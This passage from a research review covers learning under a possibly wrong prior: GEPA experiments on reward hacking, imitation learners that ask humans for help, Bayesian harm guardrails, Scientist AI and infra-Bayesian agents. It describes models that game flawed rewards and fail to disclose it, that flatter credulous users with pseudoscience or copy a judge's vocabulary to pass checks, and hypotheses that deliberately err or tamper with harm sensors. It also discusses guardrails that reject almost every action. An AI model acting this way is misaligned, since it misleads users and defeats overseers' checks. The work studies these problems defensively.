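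4. The process repeats, keeping the prompts that score best.

*GEPA* (2025) introduced the method and reports that it beat the leading prompt optimizer by more than 10%, including a 12% gain in accuracy on problems from a mathematics competition. The prompt corresponds to $Z$ here, because the model's weights stay fixed and anything new it learns has to be in the text.

Biddulph and Carroll used GEPA to study reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward instead of doing what its designers want. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to raise its reward, can teach such tricks without leaving a readable record of them. The researchers built three settings with deliberate flaws:

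| Setting | Task | Flaw in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted questions | Answer multiple-choice questions, half of which come with a hint at a wrong answer | Rewards following the hint |
| Targeted flattery | Reply to simulated users who have mistaken or speculative ideas | Rewards agreeing with users who trust AI uncritically |
| Word chains | Link words through common phrases, then criticize the result | Admitting a weak link can lower the score |

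They checked whether the optimized prompts described the trick the model had learned to use. For models trained by reinforcement learning, they checked the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. At similar rates of hacking, the prompts described the trick more consistently than the chains of thought did in all three settings. Prompts that caused frequent hacking described it in "a significant majority of cases".

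One especially clear prompt from the flattery setting instructed the model to look through its notes on each user. The model was to explain to users who checked advice with doctors or lawyers that their suspicions were unfounded, but confirm the suspicions of users who acted on advice without reviewing it, citing hidden technology as support. Models trained by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned that they treated the two kinds of user differently.

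A trick that is written in readable text can also be deleted. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model remove only the instructions that described hacking. The flawed reward generally fell, but hacking became less frequent and performance on the intended task improved. Similarly, a text fitted to Barnes's dog photographs might contain the snow rule, which a reader could delete.

Christiano's scheme would use people's judgments during the search. GEPA maximizes only the reward, which corresponds roughly to the fit to $D$ in his objective, and people judge the prompt's plausibility only after the search ends. Deleting the snow rule at that stage doesn't supply the correct description of a husky, which a prior applied during the search would have favoured.

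The experiment also involved only short texts and known flaws. Each run of GEPA produces one prompt, which Biddulph and Carroll think a person could inspect carefully. They designed the flaws themselves, so they knew what to look for and could measure performance on the intended task. The results don't show that people could find a harmful passage in a library, or recognise one if they couldn't check the answers it led to.

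### What the prompts missed

In two of the three settings, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, so making the learned strategy readable reduced performance. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words, which is also Barnes's main worry about a $Z$ made of text. They narrowed the gap by showing the optimizer sample answers from a model that had already learned the task through reinforcement learning, even without that model's chain of thought. This resembles Barnes's idea of starting the search for $Z$ from a network already fitted to the data, and it suggests that people could put part of what such a network has learned into words.

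Other comparisons of prompts and weights have had mixed results. Wahi (2026) reports in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that GEPA did well with relatively few trial runs in its developers' tests, while other studies found that simpler prompt searches or changes to the weights worked better on some tasks. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found in *p1* that the benefits of prompt optimization vary widely by task. To explain why, they separate differences in reward due to the prompt from those due to randomness in the model's answers.

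If randomness dominates, a search can't easily distinguish a better prompt from a lucky one. Suppose one prompt leads to correct answers 62% of the time and another 60%. If the search tries each on 100 questions, the worse prompt will score higher nearly 40% of the time. With 10,000 questions each, that would happen less than 1% of the time. Christiano's scheme assumes a very large $D$, which would help, but the search would have to score every candidate text on many examples.

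Reading a prompt also doesn't always reveal its effects. Biddulph and Carroll found a few cases where hacking continued at a lower rate after they removed the main description of it from the prompt. One prompt still described the model as a logic engine that works with a grading script. This harmless-looking phrase made the model more likely to copy the answer from a fake grading script included as a hint. Another prompt still recommended jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", which tended to make the model support users' delusions with pseudoscience.

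Christiano's scheme has a partial safeguard against this, because $f$ learns to respond to a text as people do. A person told to use the word "quantum" probably wouldn't start endorsing delusions. In prompt optimization, the search can exploit any effect a phrase has on the model, even one it wouldn't have on a person. The experiment therefore doesn't test how well a network can learn to imitate people who take a text as given.

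The prompts also failed to reveal habits the model already had. In an early version of the word-chain setting, the model often left out the self-criticism even before optimization, so the optimizer had no need to recommend leaving it out. For the experiment to work, the researchers had to change the task so that the model would list possible faults. Christiano's rule that $f$ must learn only to imitate people guards against the same problem.

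A search over text can also exploit mistakes in the scoring. Wahi describes a system in use at a company, in which a language model judged whether another model gave the right reasons for its decisions. One revision of the prompt raised the share of reasons that passed from 23.1% to 80.0% because it copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not improve. The network that scores candidates for $Z$ could also reward wording in this way, and Barnes's retraining would only partly help, because people can be swayed by wording too. The separate measure of precision revealed the problem in Wahi's example, but questions that nobody can check would have no such measure.

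## How can a predictor guard against a prior that may be wrong?

A predictor can deal with a bad prior by learning people's prior, or it can accept that its prior may be wrong and limit the harm. To limit the harm, it can ask a person when its plausible hypotheses disagree, or reject an action if any plausible hypothesis implies that it is dangerous. It can also use a set of priors instead of one, and judge each choice by its worst case across the set.

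### Asking a person for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study a program that imitates a person's decisions and can hand any decision back to that person. Its hypotheses are models of the person, and each gives a probability to every action the person might take. The imitator repeats four steps:

1. Rank the hypotheses by posterior probability.
2. Keep each hypothesis whose posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it.
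3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives it, and take the action with that probability.
4. If the hypotheses disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, ask the person to choose, and update on the answer.

Suppose a doctor chooses between two drugs. The imitator gives equal prior weight to two hypotheses, that the doctor picks the first drug 50% of the time and that the doctor picks it 90% of the time. After the doctor has picked it five times in a row, the hypotheses have posteriors of 5% and 95%, as for the two coins. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, the imitator keeps both hypotheses. It picks the first drug with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.1, and asks the doctor with probability 0.4. If the doctor picks the first drug three more times, the posterior of the 50% hypothesis falls below 1%, so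 the imitator drops that hypothesis and stops asking.

Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of the imitator ever dropping this hypothesis is at most $\alpha/w$, which is 2% here. As long as the imitator keeps it, the probability that it takes any given action on its own is never higher than the probability that the person would take it. Counting the times the imitator asks, no action is more than twice as likely at any step as it would be if the person decided alone. Such increases can add up over many steps, so the paper also bounds the probability of whole sequences of events. The rarer a disaster would be with the person in charge, the lower the limit on its probability with the imitator, though this limit falls slowly. Unlike earlier guarantees for imitation, this one does not require an environment that restarts after a mistake.

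If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$E\Bigl[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Bigr] \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\Bigl(\frac{24}{w}+12\Bigr).$$

The sum is finite, so the imitator's queries become less and less frequent. But to hold $\alpha/w$ at 2%, engineers must reduce $\alpha$ in proportion to $w$, and the bound then grows roughly as $1/w^4$. If the truth's prior weight is ten times smaller, the bound is about 10,000 times larger.

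Performance can be far better than the bound. In a toy example, an imitator with 531,441 hypotheses learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, on about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. If the hypotheses start with equal weight, the right-hand side of the formula is about $10^{50}$.

### How many questions are unavoidable?

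In comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's post about the paper, Christiano describes a case in which no method could avoid catastrophe with many fewer questions. There are a million equally weighted hypotheses and a million decisions. On one unknown decision, every false hypothesis recommends the same catastrophic action and only the true one recommends something else. On each of the others, a single false hypothesis differs from all the rest. An imitator that followed the majority would make only one mistake, but that mistake would be the catastrophe. Because the imitator can't tell whether the hypothesis that differs is the true one, it must ask on every decision, so the number of questions grows as $1/w$.

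Cohen replied that real cases would be much easier at first. Most false hypotheses are wrong about ordinary things, so each early question would eliminate many of them. The remaining hypotheses would be those that can predict well but err on purpose, like the agents in the malign-prior argument.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, then sketched a method whose cost depends on how common such hypotheses are. Assume that there are two possible actions, that every hypothesis predicts the person's choice with certainty, and that malign hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most $\varepsilon$. The imitator discards every hypothesis with less weight than $w$. It acts on its own if the remaining hypotheses all agree, or if one action leads by more than $\varepsilon$, since malign hypotheses can't account for such a lead. Otherwise it asks. At first each question eliminates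 about half of the remaining weight. Later each question eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the total is roughly

$$\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{w}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $w = 0.00001$, this is about 110 questions, compared with 100,000 for $1/w$.

Christiano agreed that this settles the question for predictable people, and expected the second term to become $(\varepsilon/w)^2$ for people whose choices are partly random. He was more worried that $\varepsilon/w$ could be enormous. If hypotheses are a trillion bits long, a malign one could easily be 100 bits shorter than the true one, which would give it $2^{100}$ times the weight. Cohen expected malign hypotheses to be longer, because they must work out the truth and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than one of its own parts if it generates that part instead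 of storing it. Neither had a way to estimate $\varepsilon/w$.

### Could a trained network do this?

The algorithm needs a ranked list of hypotheses, but ordinary training produces one network. One commenter on Cohen's post thought most of the danger comes from the ways gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating. Kosoy suggested training a population of networks from different starting weights, or training a second network to make the opposite prediction and comparing how easily each one learns. Christiano objected that running many networks for each decision could multiply the computation required by $\varepsilon/w$.

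A small population also might not include a network that is right. Its networks could all give the same wrong answer, like the networks trained only on fair coins, and an imitator that relied on their disagreement would then never ask. Engineers could instead train a single network on many simulated worlds and let it decline to answer when unsure. That would give good evidence of safety in worlds like the simulated ones, but the real world may be different. The theorem is a useful target for engineers, but nobody has shown that a trained network meets its conditions.

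### Acting on the worst plausible hypothesis

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply the same idea to a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes. It keeps the hypotheses that pass the $\alpha$ test and uses the highest probability of harm that any of them gives. If $K$ is the set of kept hypotheses, $h^*$ is the truth and $\alpha < \delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step,

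$$P(\text{harm} \mid h^*, D) \le \max_{h \in K} P(\text{harm} \mid h, D).$$

In the bridge example, the true hypothesis, that heavy lorries bring the bridge down, has a weight of only 1%. The average forecast therefore puts the risk from a heavy lorry at 1%, and a rule that rejects risks above 5% would let the lorry cross. With $\alpha = 0.001$, the guardrail keeps the true hypothesis, puts the risk at 100% and stops the lorry.

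The guarantee holds because data rarely count heavily against the truth. Averaged over observations drawn from the true hypothesis,

$$\sum_x P(x \mid h^*)\,\frac{1}{P(h^* \mid x)} = \frac{1}{P(h^*)}\sum_x P(x) \le \frac{1}{P(h^*)},$$

so one divided by the truth's posterior never rises on average. For a fair coin with a prior of 50%, it starts at 2. It rises to 2.8 after heads and falls to 1.2 after tails, which average 2. A positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has at most a probability $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. The truth's posterior therefore has at most that probability of ever falling to $\delta w$. Cohen's $\alpha/w$ bound follows in the same way.

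If the data are IID, the guardrail can use only the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. But the guarantee holds only after some unknown number of observations.

The guardrail can also help when the records of harm may be unreliable. One hypothesis might predict when harm occurs, and another might predict when the sensors record it. Both fit the data equally well as long as the sensors work, so a guardrail with a small enough $\alpha$ keeps both. If the hypothesis about actual harm counts tampering with the sensors as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper.

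Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that explodes if a payout is too high. Each game lasted up to 25 plays. With a small $\alpha$, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With a large $\alpha$, it allowed many dangerous actions. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail using the average forecast, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse. There were 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, so a 95% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below 0.00005, which is well within the range where the guardrail was overcautious.

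Each check also covers only one action. Even a guardrail that used the true hypothesis allowed many deaths when it accepted risks of up to 10% per action, since 25 actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of an explosion.

### Scientist AI

This work is part of a research programme led by Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system built around a predictor with no goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues gave a formal argument that such a predictor would be safe.

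The predictor learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language. Its training data keep claims separate from facts. If Alice writes that a bridge is safe, the data record that she wrote it, and the predictor has to infer whether the bridge is safe. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. During use, a guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that giving it would raise the risk of harm too much compared with staying silent.

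The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R.$$

Suppose randomly initialized predictors are grouped by their training loss. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were $10^{-12}$ and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion, but the theorem doesn't supply either number. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would require a predictor to underestimate risks on many questions in a coordinated way, and random errors would almost never produce that pattern. But a single agent inside the predictor could coordinate all of those errors, so the argument depends on how rare such agents are under the network's implicit prior, which is also the question in the malign-prior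 argument.

The theorem also gives little protection against a wrong prior. Its guarantee is relative to the posterior produced by the chosen prior and the data, and the paper excludes harm from honest mistakes from that guarantee. If the prior gave the weak-bridge hypothesis a weight of one in a billion, an honest predictor would report that a heavy lorry could cross safely. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a safe system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

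### Using a set of priors

To set $\alpha$, engineers need to know roughly how much weight the prior gives the truth. Cohen and colleagues say they have no general guidance on estimating this weight. Imprecise probability, a branch of statistics that represents beliefs as sets of distributions, lets a learner avoid committing to one number.

Suppose a learner knows only that the prior probability of the biased coin is between 1% and 50%. After five heads, its forecast for another head is a range, from 0.56 to 0.88. Someone offers a bet that pays £1 on heads and costs £2 on tails. At the low end of the range, the bet's expected value is $0.56 - 0.88$, a loss of 32p, so a learner that judges bets by their worst case declines it. After ten heads the range is 0.81 to 0.90, and the worst case is an expected gain of 43p, so the learner accepts the bet. But if it had allowed every prior strictly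 between 0 and 100%, its range would have stayed at 0.5 to 0.9 however many heads it saw.

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed this approach into infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to learn and act with such sets. A hypothesis can be a partial description, such as "the chance of heads is between 0.5 and 0.9 on every toss", which leaves open where in that range the chance lies and whether it changes. A coin with a 0.7 chance of heads fits this hypothesis, although it fits neither of the original two. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that give a minimum value for one recommended action in each situation and don't specify the results of any other action. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives upper and lower bounds on the reward a learner loses when its hypotheses are sets of distributions.

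Worst-case reasoning can make a learner abandon its own plans. Suppose a coin is either fair or has a 0.9 chance of heads, and the learner has no prior over the two. If the first toss is tails, the learner wins £2. If the first toss is heads, the learner can take either 60p or a ticket that pays £1 if the second toss is also heads.

| Expected value | Fair coin | Biased coin | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
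| Before the first toss, planning to take the ticket | £1.25 | £1.01 | £1.01 |
| Before the first toss, planning to take the 60p | £1.30 | £0.74 | £0.74 |
| After heads, the ticket | £0.50 | £0.90 | £0.50 |
| After heads, the 60p | £0.60 | £0.60 | £0.60 |

Before the toss, the ticket has the better worst case. After heads, the 60p does, if the learner simply updates each hypothesis and compares again. Infra-Bayesianism avoids the reversal by attaching two numbers to each hypothesis, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$, and valuing a plan with payoff $f$ as

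$$\lambda\,E[f] + b.$$

When the coin lands heads, $\lambda$ becomes the probability of heads under the hypothesis, and $b$ becomes the expected winnings from the tails that didn't happen. For the fair coin these are 0.5 and £1, so the ticket is still worth $0.5 \times 0.5 + 1$, or £1.25. For the biased coin they are 0.9 and 20p, which gives £1.01 as before. The learner therefore keeps to its plan. With only one distribution, the offset $b$ doesn't affect any choice and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

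### When no hypothesis is true

Suppose the doctor picks the first drug 70% of the time, but the imitator considers only 50% and 90%. It asks for help until the posterior of one hypothesis falls below 1%, then copies the other hypothesis and never asks again. Because it learns only from the doctor's choices, it then gets no evidence that could reveal its mistake. Tempering the posterior would only delay the point at which it stops asking. Cohen and colleagues call the requirement that one of the hypotheses be true a main weakness of their results. They think it plausible that the imitator would still avoid disasters if the closest hypothesis gave them low probability, but they haven't proved it.

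The harm guardrail fails in a similar way. With IID data, Berk's theorem implies that the guardrail will eventually limit the probability of harm under the closest hypothesis rather than the true probability, so it could report a 70% chance of harm as 50%. Bengio and colleagues say that finding bounds that need only partial explanations is an open problem.

A learner that assumes only that the chance of heads is between 0.5 and 0.9 does better here. If a bet pays £1 on heads and costs 80p on tails, the learner can count on an average gain of at least 10p, and with the 0.7 coin the average gain will be 46p. This guarantee holds as long as the range includes the true chance of heads, so it would fail for a coin with a 0.3 chance. A wider range is more likely to include the true chance but makes the forecast less informative.

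### What caution costs

The learner with the range from 0.5 to 0.9 will always decline the bet that pays £1 on heads and costs £2 on tails, because in the worst case it loses 50p on average. With the 0.7 coin, the bet gains 10p on average. No run of heads will change the learner's decision, since it assumes that it can't use past tosses to narrow the range for the next toss.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, measured the lost reward using what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent. It chose between two slot machines, one paying out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a risky world, the better machine also had a small chance of a 1,000 loss. The Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent prepared for the worse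 of the two kinds of world. Lost reward is the shortfall compared with an agent that knows the true world.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |

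In risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In safe worlds, it lost about 100 times as much as the Bayesian agent. The wrong prior was extreme, and a Bayesian agent with a more moderate one might also have avoided the trap, since a loss of 1,000 outweighs many small wins. The agents' hypotheses included both kinds of world, so the experiment tested a prior that weighted them badly, not one that left out the true world. The infra-Bayesian agent also works only for small problems with a few possible outcomes.

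How much a predictor loses by being cautious depends on what happens when it declines to act. A company can usually wait a day for someone to review a software update, but a self-driving car can't stop in the middle of a motorway to ask for help. Christiano also worried that many AI systems might all stop at the same moment. In such cases doing nothing is risky, and the predictor must forecast the consequences of that too.
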